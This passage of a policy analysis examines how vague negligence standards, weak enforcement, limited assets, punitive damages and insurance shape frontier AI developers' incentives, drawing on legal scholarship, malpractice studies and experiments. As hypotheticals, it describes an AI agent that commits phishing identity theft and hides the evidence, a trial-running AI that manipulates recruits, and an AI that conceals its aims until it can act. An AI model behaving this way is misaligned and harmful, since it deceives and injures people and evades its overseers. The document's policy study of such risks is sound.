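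In Raskolnikov's model, a firm wants a benefit of fixed size, such as a tax saving, and chooses how much effort to spend on making its position defensible. Its expected gain is the benefit times the chance that the authorities uphold its position, minus the cost of the effort. Extra effort improves the odds slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again once the position is strong. A developer that wants to release a model might decide how many outside evaluations to buy in the same way. It might also decide not to release the model because no amount of evaluation is worth the cost, an option that Calfee and Craswell do not examine.

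When Raskolnikov recalculated their simulations, the zigzag disappeared. As uncertainty grew, the firm's care rose and then fell, but its chance of winning fell throughout, from nearly 100% to 45%. The firm chose essentially the best level of risk for society at two very different levels of uncertainty. It was almost sure to win at the lower level and had a 50% chance at the higher one. In the table above, the developer's chance of winning (third column) likewise falls from 93% to 48% while its risk goes down and then up.

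The same behaviour therefore means different things under the two accounts. Some regulators deliberately leave rules vague because they believe a nervous company will stay well within the law. Raskolnikov thinks they are mistaken, at least if they want firms to obey the law. In one simulation, a firm that learns more about the standard cuts its effort from 0.60 to 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1, yet the chance that its position is upheld rises from 84% to 98%. A regulator who sees the reduced effort may think the firm has become more aggressive, even though its legal position is stronger.

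For catastrophic risk, though, the size of the risk a developer runs matters more than its legal odds. In the illustration, a developer that runs a 0.82% risk with a 77% chance of winning is safer for the public than one that runs a 0.85% risk with a 93% chance. If the aim is to prevent harm, some vagueness can help even though it weakens every company's legal position. Raskolnikov claims only that regulators appear to want more compliant conduct, not that it is better for society.

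The accounts also disagree about penalty multipliers. Calfee and Craswell use them to offset every reason a firm might escape the penalty, while Raskolnikov would offset only the chance that nobody notices the conduct. Raising the penalty to offset legal uncertainty as well would eliminate the expected gain from even the strongest legal position, turning a vague duty into a ban.

Companies may also take less care over time, even if the law stays as uncertain as before. Lawyers who advise on the same vague rule tend to settle on a common reading without any new guidance from a court or agency, and their clients then feel more certain and take less care. In one of Raskolnikov's examples, a firm believes it has a 98% chance of being upheld when the true chance is 63%. Clients also press for readings that cost them less to follow, and if nobody challenges the first deals, lawyers approve slightly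 weaker ones next. In a deliberately extreme example, this lowers the true chance of success from 91% to 19%. Raskolnikov calls the discussion of lawyers somewhat speculative because it draws on personal experience and conversations with practitioners. If it is right, several years without a judgment against a frontier developer could make the industry less careful, unless a court or regulator reminds companies that the question is still open.

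The model's other results come from simulations, not a general proof. In nine of the forty scenarios that Raskolnikov recalculated, greater certainty did not always raise the chance of being upheld, although all nine reversals involved implausibly wide distributions. The firms are risk-neutral, and their expected profits usually fall as uncertainty grows. *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, by Baker and Raskolnikov, describes this loss as larger than any benefit from adjusting their effort.

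The model's predictions are more clearly wrong when authorities rarely check compliance. It predicts that a rational firm will make no effort to comply if the chance of scrutiny is below about 10%. American tax authorities examine many uncertain positions less often than that, and the civil penalties are far too small to compensate. Yet many taxpayers, including sophisticated companies, take much more cautious positions than the model predicts, and Raskolnikov concedes that the model cannot explain why.

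## What happens when lawsuits are unlikely or the harm exceeds what the firm can pay?

The example of the $10 billion disaster assumed that somebody always sues and that the developer can always pay. Both assumptions are doubtful for frontier AI, and when either fails, the developer expects to pay for only part of the harm it causes. Economists long treated the two failures as one problem, but Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan distinguish them in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*. The distinction matters because courts can raise awards to make up for lawsuits that are never brought, but a larger award adds no deterrence when a smaller one would already take everything the company has.

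### A discount on every incentive

Suppose a disaster has happened and a court would call the developer careless. Let *k* be the chance that somebody sues and proves that the carelessness caused the harm. The developer's expected payoff is then *B*(*x*) − *kF*(*x*)*L*(*x*), and at the best level of risk for society the sign test becomes

[1 − *kF*(*x*∗)] *L*′(*x*∗) − *kF*′(*x*∗) *L*(*x*∗).

A fall in *k* makes the first term larger and the second smaller, so it always weakens the developer's incentive to take care. At first this can help, by moving a developer that was taking too much care closer to the best level. The table continues the illustration, with full damages and a standard deviation of 0.25 percentage points in the courts' standard.

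| *k*, the chance of a suit that succeeds on causation | Risk the developer chooses |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82% |
| 0.75 | 0.87% |
| 0.5 | 0.98% |
| 0.47 | 1.01% |
| 0.46 | 2.17% |
| 0.25 | 4% |

Care declines gradually until *k* reaches about 0.464. At that point the risk jumps from about 1.0% to about 2.2%, because the developer stops trying to satisfy the standard. At a risk of 1%, it has an even chance of winning in court, and a little more care improves that chance substantially. At 2.2%, it is almost certain to fall short of the standard, so a little more care reduces the expected harm but doesn't help in court. The two risk levels cost the developer the same at the jump, because the higher one saves $76 million on precautions and adds $76 million to expected damages. The public is worse off because expected harm rises by about $115 million.

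The developer takes the right amount of care when *k* is about 0.48, very close to the point of collapse, so a regulator that measured the risk at that value would find nothing wrong.

Vagueness also makes the collapse happen at a higher *k*. If everyone knew that the standard was 1%, the developer would keep meeting it until *k* fell to 0.37. Under the vague standard, a developer that runs a 1% risk still loses half of the cases that reach a verdict on its care, so it gains less by keeping its risk at 1%.

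So far *k* has been fixed, but it can rise with the size of the harm. Craswell notes that investigators may search harder for the source of a large toxic waste leak than a small one, and that victims with larger losses have more reason to hire a lawyer. An attack that shut down a power grid would draw far more investigation than one stolen bank login. A precaution that limits the size of an attack, unlike one that only makes the attack rarer, therefore also lowers *k*, which gives the developer an extra reason to take it.

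### Why the victim of an AI disaster might not win

The victim first has to connect the harm to a particular model. The developer's logs may show this connection if the attacker used the model on the developer's servers. But if the developer published the model's weights (the numbers needed to run it), the attacker could have run a copy on a private machine and left no such record. Ramakrishnan points out that the rule on causation can therefore favor developers who publish weights, the riskier kind of release, although a jury may count that choice as carelessness.

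A victim who has identified the model must also show that the developer's carelessness caused the injury. If the developer did too little testing, the victim must prove that more testing would have changed the outcome, for instance by delaying the release. Gabriel Weil considers this a serious obstacle, since nobody can trace a harmful answer back through the model's inner workings.

Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, gives an example similar to the money-making model that hacked into bank accounts. An AI agent steals people's identities through phishing emails and hides the evidence, so even a careful user would not prevent or notice the crime. Under current Rhode Island law, the victims would have to identify a specific precaution that the developer failed to take and that would have prevented the theft, and there may be none. Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, that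 would remove this requirement. The victims would instead have to prove that the agent's conduct would be a civil wrong if a person had done it, and that neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it. The developer would then be liable, however careful it had been.

Even with all the necessary documents, victims may struggle to find an expert who is able and willing to explain them to a jury. Most people who understand frontier models well work for the developers or used to. Ramakrishnan notes that former employees founded many of the leading independent testing organisations. Some of these founders probably still own shares in the developers, and their organisations depend on developers to voluntarily give them access to models. Academics also have reasons to stay on good terms with the industry.

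### How courts ease the burden of proof

Ramakrishnan thinks Weil overstates the difficulty, because courts have often relaxed the rules on causation when those rules would otherwise shut out a whole class of plausible claims. For example, when a manufacturer leaves out a warning, the victim can rarely prove that anyone would have read and obeyed it, so some courts presume that the victim would have done so (the "heeding presumption").

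A broader rule comes from *Zuchowicz v. United States*, a 1998 decision by Judge Guido Calabresi. If an act was negligent because it made a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happened, a jury may conclude that the negligence caused it. This rule could allow the claim over the skipped month of testing to succeed, even though there was only a 23% chance that skipping it caused the worm. The developer was negligent because skipping the tests made such a worm more likely, so a jury could find for the victim without proof that the tests would have stopped it.

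Courts have gone further in extreme cases. In litigation over the drug DES, they let plaintiffs who could not identify the maker recover from manufacturers in proportion to each one's market share. They also changed the rules of proof in asbestos cases, because people with cancer could seldom show whose asbestos had caused it. Dividing liability by market share would suit AI less well, because the makers of DES sold essentially the same drug, while one developer's model may be far better at hacking than another's.

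Ramakrishnan's proposal to send flagrant malfunctions straight to a jury would also help victims who lack an expert. A stronger version would require the developer to prove that it had been careful.

A plaintiff with strong evidence of carelessness can usually expect more leniency on causation, partly because juries tend to decide both questions in a single verdict. This makes *k* higher for careless developers than for careful ones, which strengthens the incentive to take care. But courts apply these doctrines unevenly, and a developer cannot know in advance which ones a judge will extend to AI. The relaxed rules raise victims' average chance of winning, but they also make any single case harder to predict.

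### The judgment-proof problem

Even a victim who is certain to win can collect no more than the company has. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) gives the example of a person with $30,000, who has no more reason to fear a $100,000 judgment than a $30,000 one. For the same reason, an electric utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage, and then spend too little on running it safely.

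Shavell shows that under strict liability, a company's care rises steadily with its assets, and a company with almost no assets takes no care. Under negligence, a company with assets below a certain level ignores the standard of care and takes only as much care as it would under strict liability. Above that level, which is lower than the cost of the harm, it meets the standard in full. Meeting the standard frees the company from liability altogether, whereas under strict liability more care only makes it less likely that the company will have to pay.

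In the illustration, a developer with $5 billion could pay for only half of the $10 billion disaster. Under strict liability, it would run a 2% risk. Under a known negligence standard of 1%, it would run a 1% risk unless its assets fell below about $3.7 billion. If the standard were uncertain, with a standard deviation of 0.25 percentage points, the developer would stop trying to meet it once its assets fell below about $4.6 billion.

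These thresholds match the ones for *k* because in both cases the developer expects to pay a fixed share of the harm. The two discounts also multiply. A developer with $7 billion and a 60% chance of facing a successful suit would keep trying to meet the standard if only one of the discounts applied. With both, it expects to pay for only 42% of the harm a court would blame it for, so it stops trying to meet the standard and runs a risk of about 2.4%.

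Shavell's model assumes that taking care does not use up the company's money. When it does, *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that companies take more care under strict liability than under negligence, the reverse of Shavell's ranking. A court cannot seize money already spent on precautions, so precautions effectively cost less for a company that may go bankrupt. But Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, notes that this effect matters less as the probability of harm falls. The effect is small for a catastrophe with a 1% chance of happening.

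### Can negligence restore the incentive?

Ramakrishnan applies the theory to a developer with less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of property damage, and the other is more profitable but carries a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion. Strict liability gives the developer no reason to choose the safer release, since either disaster would take everything it has. Under negligence, the safer release may help persuade a jury that the developer was careful, and even a modest improvement in those odds is worth a lot to a developer that could lose everything.

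A second example shows the extent of this argument. A catastrophe would do $200 billion of damage, and the developer has $5 billion. The developer can either buy one of three safety regimes or take no special precautions. The last column gives its expected cost under strict liability, under which it loses its entire $5 billion if the catastrophe happens.

| Safety regime | Price | Chance of catastrophe | Price plus expected harm | Price plus expected liability |
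|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

The comprehensive regime is best for society, but under strict liability the developer chooses the basic one. Moving up to the advanced regime would cost it another $40 million and save only $25 million in expected liability.

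Ramakrishnan writes that negligence liability gives the developer "a significant rational incentive" to adopt either of the better regimes, and that the strength of this incentive depends on how well courts recognise reductions in risk. If a court always clears developers that use the advanced regime and always holds liable those that use the basic one, the incentive is large enough for the developer to buy the advanced regime, which costs $50 million in total, compared with $60 million for the basic one.

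However, no court could make the comprehensive regime worth buying, because it costs $200 million, twice what the developer expects to lose if it takes no precautions at all. Insisting on it would do more harm than a lenient court would, because the developer would go back to the basic regime if the advanced one could not satisfy the court.

The developer will adopt the advanced regime only if the court is fairly predictable. If judges always condemn the basic regime, the developer will pay for the advanced one only if they clear it more than 60% of the time. If they condemn the basic regime less than 80% of the time, the developer will not upgrade even if the advanced regime is certain to be cleared. It also will not upgrade if the court is perfectly accurate but *k* is below 0.8. In this example, a rather vague standard or some difficulty in proving causation is enough to cancel the advantage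 of negligence.

A richer developer would take more care. Under strict liability, it would buy the comprehensive regime once it had about $37.5 billion, and under a known negligence standard, once it had $30 billion. The largest frontier developers are worth more than that, so the limit on what they can pay would matter mainly in even larger disasters. But a company's market value could collapse after a catastrophe, leaving much less for the victims to collect.

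Ramakrishnan also argues that the liability rule affects who makes decisions inside a company. Under negligence, the general counsel can tell the company's leaders that thorough testing offers some protection from bankruptcy. Under strict liability, the lawyers can't make that argument, and businesspeople and programmers, who may be less sensitive to these risks, make more of the decisions.

### Gambling with a company that is already lost

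A developer keeps building models during the years a lawsuit can take. Ramakrishnan warns that a company facing ruin may "gamble for resurrection", taking large risks in the hope of earning enough to survive the judgment. The idea comes from corporate finance, since the owners of a nearly bankrupt company keep the winnings if a gamble succeeds, while creditors bear most of the loss if it fails.

Suppose a developer with $5 billion is certain to lose a $20 billion lawsuit. If it operates cautiously, its owners end up with nothing. If it rushes out a new model, it has a 10% chance of earning $30 billion and a 90% chance of earning nothing and causing another $5 billion of harm. The release does, on average, $1.5 billion more harm than good. But if it succeeds, the owners keep $15 billion after paying the judgment, so the gamble is worth $1.5 billion to them on average.

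Frontier developers are already racing to build more capable systems, so the obvious gamble for a company in distress would be to go faster. Liability would then increase the risk it was meant to reduce. Ramakrishnan thinks a negligence rule reduces this problem, because the company has some hope of winning and knows that reckless behaviour before the trial could turn the jury against it. The prospect of a government bailout would not remove the incentive to gamble, because directors and senior staff could still lose their money and standing if the company failed. The argument rests on theory and on how distressed firms generally behave, as no frontier developer has yet faced such a judgment.

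### Punitive damages for warning shots

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, wants liability to be the main way of controlling frontier AI, which requires a way to deter harms that developers couldn't pay for. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* proposes to charge developers for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. When an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse, the court would add punitive damages for the uninsurable risk the developer took, meaning the risk of a harm too large for any company or insurer to pay for.

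In Weil's example, a drug company asks an AI system to run a clinical trial. The system cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer terrible side effects. Ordinary damages would cover their injuries. Weil would add a sum for the danger the incident revealed, because a system with the same hidden faults might have behaved well until it could do far more harm.

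The proposal depends on how often such warning shots occur. Weil calculates that if there are 1,000 of them for every uninsurable catastrophe, punitive damages can account for the risk of a catastrophe up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss. If a developer and its insurers can pay at most $10 billion in one case, the damages could then account for the risk of $10 trillion of harm, but only $100 billion if there are ten warning shots per catastrophe. Weil concedes that liability works poorly if warning shots are rare, and would then consider requiring official approval before release, as for new drugs.

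Small incidents could well be rare for the danger that worries Weil most. An AI system that understood its situation might hide its aims until it could achieve them, and so cause no small incidents beforehand. A developer might also learn to prevent the small incidents without making the catastrophe less likely. Weil would try to avoid this by allowing the extra damages only where the cheapest ways of preventing the smaller harm would also reduce the larger risk.

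Courts would need to estimate how likely a disaster that never happened had been, and how much harm it would have caused. Weil admits that nobody has reliable methods for this and asks safety researchers to develop them. Two juries could reach estimates that differ by a factor of a hundred, so the size of the award would be about as uncertain as the standard of care.

American law also limits punitive damages. They are generally reserved for reckless or malicious conduct, and Weil's proposal would extend them to developers that had followed the best practices of the time. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. A warning shot that did $10 million of damage would support less than $100 million in punitive damages, far too little to reflect a trillion-dollar risk. An award large enough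 to reflect that risk might also leave the developer close to bankruptcy, which would give it the reason to gamble that Ramakrishnan describes.

### Compulsory insurance

Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* also recommends that legislatures require liability insurance for training and deploying advanced systems. Insurance would increase how much courts could collect after each warning shot and make developers pay for part of the risk in advance, through their premiums.

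Companies that cannot pay for the harm they might do have little reason to insure themselves voluntarily. In Shavell's example, a person with $30,000 who bought a $100,000 policy would spend seven tenths of the premium covering losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. Uncertainty about the standard of care gives companies slightly more reason to insure. A company that knows it has met a clear standard needs no insurance, but a cautious company that fears a mistaken verdict might buy some.

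Requiring liability insurance by law increases the incentive to take care if insurers can see how careful their customers are. Shavell's 2005 article gives the example of a person with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, lowering the risk by a tenth of a percentage point saves this person $100 in expected liability. With $500,000 of cover and a premium that reflects how careful the person is, the same reduction in risk saves $500.

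Ramakrishnan's developer would benefit in the same way. If it had to insure the whole $200 billion and the insurer based the premium on its safety regime, the price of each regime plus the premium would equal the total cost to society, so the developer would choose the comprehensive regime and pay $400 million in all. Under strict liability, it would make the same choice with partial insurance, as long as the policy covered a little more than $32.5 billion on top of the developer's own $5 billion.

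If the insurer could not observe the developer's care, full cover would make matters worse. The developer would pay the same premium whatever it did and lose nothing in a catastrophe, so it would buy none of the safety regimes. The insurer would expect this and charge $4 billion, most of what the developer owns. It is much harder to judge whether a developer has tested a model well enough than to check whether a factory has installed sprinklers. Weil acknowledges that insurers would need better ways to evaluate models before they could set premiums.

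Compulsory insurance can also exclude companies that ought to operate. Shavell (1986) describes a chemical plant where an accident could cost millions of dollars but is so unlikely that expected losses are only about $100,000. A rule requiring $2 million in assets would close the plant if the owner had less, even if the owner would gladly pay the $100,000. Compulsory insurance is less restrictive because the owner needs only enough money for the premium. But a small AI company that won't earn money for years might not be able to afford even the premium, although its model would do more good than expected harm.

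Insurance doesn't solve the problem of unlikely lawsuits either. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, told California's advisers on frontier AI that insurance probably won't work without liability. A liability insurer pays only when its customer is liable. If victims can prove their case only half the time, the insurer expects to pay half as much and can charge half the premium, so the developer's incentive to take care is reduced as much as it would be without insurance. Shavell's *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984) concludes that it is generally better to combine liability with safety regulation than to rely on either alone, because some victims do not sue, some companies cannot pay and regulators lack perfect information.

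## What have uncertain standards done in other fields and in experiments?

In theory, a vague standard can make people more or less careful, so only evidence can show which effect dominates. The longest record comes from medicine. American malpractice law requires doctors to take reasonable care, which courts usually measure against the customs of the profession. Laboratory experiments involve far smaller stakes, but an experimenter can change the uncertainty while keeping the average penalty the same, which is hard to do in medical practice.

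### Malpractice law and defensive medicine

Economists use the term "defensive medicine" for tests and treatments that a doctor orders mainly out of fear of a lawsuit. It is a form of over-compliance if the care does less good than it costs. Defensive medicine is hard to measure because nearly every patient can sue, so researchers have few patients who cannot sue to use as a comparison.

*Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (Kessler and McClellan, 1996) uses changes in state law during the late 1980s. The data cover all elderly patients in Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, who were treated for serious heart disease in 1984, 1987 and 1990. Medical spending on these patients fell by 5% to 9% in states that passed reforms directly reducing the legal pressure on doctors, such as caps on damages. Deaths and complications did not change substantially. Comparing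 states over time removes lasting differences between them, but the results could still mislead if costs in the reforming states were already changing at a different rate.

In *How Liability Law Affects Medical Productivity*, Kessler and McClellan (2002) found that malpractice pressure affects diagnostic decisions more than treatment decisions. They also found that doctors practise much less defensively under policies that make defending a claim quicker and less hostile. Insurance usually pays malpractice damages, so the ordeal of a lawsuit may be a large part of what doctors fear.

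The US Military Health System offers a cleaner comparison, because federal law bars active-duty service members from suing over treatment by military doctors on a base. Their dependants and military retirees can sue over the same treatment, and anyone can sue over treatment at a civilian hospital under contract with the military.

In *Defensive Medicine*, Frakes and Gruber (2019) studied inpatients in this system, using records of nearly 12 million people from 2003 to 2013. They compared active-duty patients treated on and off base, then subtracted the same difference for patients who could sue in both places, to remove the effect of the hospitals. They also looked at closures of base hospitals, which moved many active-duty patients to places where they could sue.

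Both methods showed about 5% less spending on patients who could not sue. These patients also had 22% less diagnostic testing, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018). They did no worse on measures such as death and readmission to hospital. Frakes and Gruber call the evidence suggestive. Military doctors are more likely than others to be salaried, which may change how they respond to the threat of a lawsuit, and service members are healthier than most patients.

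The health results matter more here than the spending results because theory predicts that doctors will take less care when liability falls, whether they were taking too much before or too little. If they had been taking too little, a further cut in care should have hurt patients noticeably.

Death and readmission are crude measures, though, because a test can be worth having without affecting either. Frakes and Jena (2015) used clinically validated measures of treatment quality and still found that liability improves quality only modestly. However, Currie and MacLeod (2008) reported that reductions in liability were associated with more preventable harm to patients. The most likely interpretation is that fear of lawsuits leads to a good deal of extra testing and slightly better treatment, which would be over-compliance for many patients but not for all.

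A small change in total spending could also hide larger, opposing changes in what doctors do. *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine Revisited* points out that fear of a lawsuit may lead doctors to avoid some treatments altogether, and can discourage others from performing risky procedures for profit. Both reactions reduce spending, while defensive tests raise it.

### When courts changed the standard itself

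The reforms above changed what a doctor could lose, but some states instead changed the standard of care, comparing doctors with colleagues across the country instead of nearby. *The Impact of Medical Liability Standards on Regional Variations in Physician Behavior* (Frakes, 2013) estimated that this closed 30% to 50% of the gap between state and national rates for various treatments and diagnostic procedures. *Do Physicians Respond to Liability Standards?* (Frakes et al., 2015) found that surgery rates in individual counties also moved toward the national rate, with a stronger effect in rural counties.

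Doctors therefore respond to what the standard requires as well as to the threat of liability. But a standard based on custom encourages them to practice as their colleagues do, which for some means treating less. It also gives doctors who already follow custom little reason to improve on it. Frakes and Jena suggest this weak incentive as an explanation for liability's modest effect on quality.

Medical custom makes "reasonable care" much less vague for doctors than it is for AI developers. None of these studies changed only the vagueness of the standard, either. They show how professionals respond to liability under a fairly familiar standard, so evidence on the effect of vagueness itself has to come from experiments.

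### Uncertainty about the penalty

Baker, Harel and Kugler (2004), in *The Virtues of Uncertainty in Law*, ran an experiment with 44 students at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. In each of 27 rounds, a student could keep 40 shekels (about $8), or take another 30 and risk "being caught" and fined. The students received real money based on two rounds that the computer picked at random.

In one version, the student knew there was a 30% chance of a 50-shekel fine. In another, the chance was either 20% or 40% and the fine was either 40 or 60 shekels. Sometimes the two possibilities were equally likely, and sometimes the student had no information about which was more likely. The average fine was the same across versions, if unknown odds are treated as even. Taking the money always had the higher average payoff, by 15 shekels in this example.

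The table shows how often students took it. Each figure covers 132 decisions.

| | Known fine | Two possible fines, equally likely | Two possible fines, odds unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known chance of a fine | 57% | 40% | 37% |
| Two possible chances, equally likely | 45% | 33% | 29% |
| Two possible chances, odds unknown | 39% | 33% | 23% |

Violations fell by more than half between the top left corner and the bottom right. Most of the drop came from replacing a single known number with two equally likely ones. Hiding the odds as well had a smaller and less reliable effect. This surprised one of the experimenters, who had predicted from earlier research that people would prefer uncertain penalties to certain ones.

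Baker and colleagues tentatively conclude that reforms to make punitive damages more predictable could weaken deterrence even if the average award stayed the same. On that view, wide variation in jury awards after AI accidents would help deter developers. But a firm that cares only about averages would have taken the money in every version of the experiment, so the effect carries over to AI developers only if their managers dislike risk for its own sake.

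In *Ambiguity and enforcement*, Calford and DeAngelo (2022) suggest, based on a theoretical analysis, that police who want to reduce crime should conceal where they will patrol if offenders dislike uncertainty and reveal it if offenders like uncertainty. They tested this theory in a laboratory experiment.

### Uncertainty about what the law forbids

Unlike the students in Jerusalem, who always knew which choice could lead to a fine, a developer deciding whether a month of testing is enough does not know whether stopping there would be a violation.

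Stevenson (2004), in *Toward a New Theory of Notice and Deterrence*, argues that people are more careful to avoid conduct that might be criminal when they are unsure what the law prohibits. Stevenson adds that society loses little from excessive caution about crime, because conduct close to a crime is seldom valuable. This second point applies poorly to AI, because releasing a useful model can be nearly the same act as releasing a dangerous one.

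Feldman and Teichman (2009), in *Are All Legal Probabilities Created Equal?*, tested how people respond to doubt about whether they will be caught and doubt about what the law prohibits. Several hundred students in Israel and the United States answered questions about a hypothetical situation. The expected penalty was the same for everyone, but the source of the doubt varied. For instance, the expected fine is the same whether conduct is clearly illegal and the authorities catch half of those who do it, or they catch everyone but there is only an even chance that a court will find the conduct illegal. The students were less willing to comply when the doubt concerned the content of the law, although economists generally treat the two cases alike.

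The students had nothing to lose by their answers. In *Ambiguity induces opportunistic rule breaking and erodes social norms*, Molleman, Nosenzo and Venema (2023) tested how 1,620 Americans behaved in an online task with money at stake. Each participant moved a circle past a traffic light to a finish line and lost 5 pence of a £1 bonus for every second it took. The instructions said the rule was to wait for green, and participants knew that nobody would punish them for ignoring it.

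When the light went straight from red to green after 12 seconds, 58% waited for green, the same share as in earlier research with this task. When it turned yellow after 9 seconds, before turning green at 12, 39% waited for green. Going on yellow instead of waiting saved 15 pence. The share who went on red did not change, so the yellow light affected only people who would otherwise have obeyed. In a companion study with other participants, people disapproved less of bending the rule when the yellow light made it ambiguous.

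Because the task involved no penalty, it shows how people use ambiguity as an excuse, but not whether ambiguity would make them fear punishment. Someone facing a ruinous fine might well stop at yellow. Still, the experiment gives a reason to doubt that vagueness makes people careful when enforcement is weak.

Other people's behaviour also affects compliance. With an unambiguous light, seeing an earlier participant go at 9 seconds reduced compliance from 58% to 39%, the same fall that the yellow light caused. Seeing someone wait for green raised it only to 64%. A bad example combined with a yellow light reduced compliance no further than either one alone, which suggests that many people need just one excuse. *Social norms, self-interest and ambiguity of legal norms* (Feldman and Harel, 2008) found that precise rules and vague standards had similar effects on compliance until participants learned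 what others were doing, and different effects afterwards.

Vagueness can also hinder people who want to do well. In *Experimental analysis of the effect of standards on compliance and performance* (2018), Feldman and two colleagues asked participants to edit a document, with either general or detailed instructions. Some participants also received a reminder about good faith, and some knew their work would be reviewed. Detailed instructions led to better editing than general ones. This advantage depends on knowing what good work consists of, which is easier to specify for editing than for the safety of a new AI model.

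A clear demand may change behavior even without a threat. In an experiment discussed in Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, publicly announcing the socially desirable level of a risky activity significantly reduced that activity before any sanctions applied. The review contrasts this with real negligence trials, where the judge's instructions do not tell the jury what reasonable care requires. Hoeft, Kurschilgen and Mill (2025) likewise found in *Norms as obligations* that people given a norm tend to follow it without looking for further information.

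The form of liability may also convey a moral message. In *Laws and Norms*, an experiment by Deffains, Espinosa and Fluet, participants could profit from actions that might harm strangers. Liability rules strengthened considerate behaviour, and strict liability seemed to do so more than negligence. In *Relative Performance of Liability Rules*, Angelova, Attanasi and Hiriart (2012) studied environmental disasters that a firm could not always pay for, and found that the two rules performed equally.

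### Companies and their lawyers

A company's legal advisers may disagree about how to interpret the law. *Do Lawyers Know Uncertainty when They See It?* reports an experiment in which 215 law students considered four cases. It tested the theory that judges and lawyers both make random errors about where the standard lies. If so, lawyers will often give widely different odds for the same case, and each lawyer's estimate will tend to match that lawyer's own opinion of who ought to win. The results largely supported the theory.

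Calfee and Craswell's models assume that a firm knows the odds it faces. If each firm instead acts on its own lawyers' guess, the same vague standard could make one AI developer too careful and its rival too careless. These mistakes would not offset each other for the public, because a single careless developer could cause a catastrophe.

Companies can also respond to a vague duty by producing evidence of care without taking much care. In many fields of American law, a company can reduce or escape liability by showing that it had an "effective" compliance programme, such as a code of conduct with training and internal checks. Under the federal sentencing guidelines for organisations, the programme must be "reasonably designed, implemented, and enforced", but failing to prevent a particular offence does not by itself make it ineffective.

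Krawiec (2003), in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, argues that this arrangement rewards companies for appearing to comply. The outward signs of a good compliance programme are easy to copy, and a court that examines the programme after a violation cannot easily tell whether it ever worked. A company that profits from misconduct can therefore use a programme to gain legal protection while continuing the misconduct.

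Honest companies also spend more, because a court may treat a firm harshly if its compliance programme is less extensive than is normal in its industry. Krawiec cites an estimate that American companies spent $200 million to $300 million a year on diversity training, with mixed results at best. The law could thus lead companies to spend heavily on compliance and still comply too little. The basic economic model leaves out this possibility because all care reduces harm in that model.

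Krawiec focuses on criminal sentencing, corporate and securities law, and employment discrimination, and reports growing evidence that compliance programmes do not deter misconduct. Such evidence is hard to interpret because an effective programme may uncover more violations and make the company look worse. Krawiec also accepts that most managers probably want to prevent violations.

Many legal scholars take a more favourable view. Jennifer Arlen and Reinier Kraakman argued in 1997 for reducing the criminal liability of companies with compliance programmes. Harvey Pitt and Karl Groskaufmanis had gone further in 1990, calling corporate self-regulation a better way than tort or criminal liability to meet society's expectations of business.

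The medical studies offer some evidence against the most cynical view. When courts adopted national standards, doctors changed how often they operated, which is a change in treatment and not just in paperwork. The extra tests in military hospitals are more ambiguous. Patients did have them, but a test that protects the doctor without helping the patient is close to what Krawiec describes.

### How similar are frontier AI developers?

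Doctors treat similar conditions again and again, and courts have judged their mistakes for generations. AI developers have a comparable record only for frequent, smaller harms, such as those in the lawsuits over chatbots, so they have much less experience and case law to guide them in preventing a catastrophe.

Professional custom is also weaker in AI. A doctor has many thousands of colleagues, most of whom are not direct competitors, whereas only a handful of companies build frontier models. Courts could come to treat the safety frameworks these companies publish as the custom of the industry, and the companies would then be setting their own legal standard. The limit that Frakes and Jena describe would be more serious here, because a few firms could keep the standard low by not improving.

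Medicine and frontier AI also differ in insurance. Malpractice insurers can draw on long records of claims and can usually pay the awards. The hospital results therefore provide little evidence about how a company behaves when neither it nor its insurers could pay for the harm.

An important similarity between the experiments and AI development is that participants could see what others did. Developers watch one another closely, and the traffic-light results suggest that a company that took a shortcut would influence its rivals more than one that held back. But the participants were individuals playing for small sums of money. A developer has lawyers and shareholders, and might respond less to guilt and more to the size of the penalty.

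Frontier developers have most in common with Krawiec's companies, because they too are organisations that write their own policies and keep the records a court would later examine. It may be even harder to judge whether a safety policy works than whether a code of conduct does.

Developers also bear more of the cost of extra care than doctors do. A doctor who orders an unnecessary test usually passes the cost to an insurer and may earn a fee. A developer pays for its own testing and loses time to competitors while the tests run, so the same legal pressure would probably lead a developer to add less care than a doctor would.

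## Have lawsuits changed how AI developers handle safety?

The suits over chatbots and self-harm come closest to a real test of how vague standards affect AI developers. No statute specified beforehand which safeguards were enough. Families sued under negligence and product liability law after a death, and the companies changed their products. The first suit, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, was against a company that makes companion chatbots. *Raine v. OpenAI*, the first known wrongful-death suit against OpenAI, applied similar legal theories to a frontier AI developer.

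### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI let people hold open-ended conversations with artificial characters, most of them designed by other users. Megan Garcia sued the company in a Florida federal court in October 2024, alleging that long, intimate exchanges with its chatbots had led her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, to take his own life (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). She also sued the company's two founders and Google, which had recently rehired them in a $2.7 billion deal. Her claims included negligence, defective design, failure to warn and deceptive trade practices.

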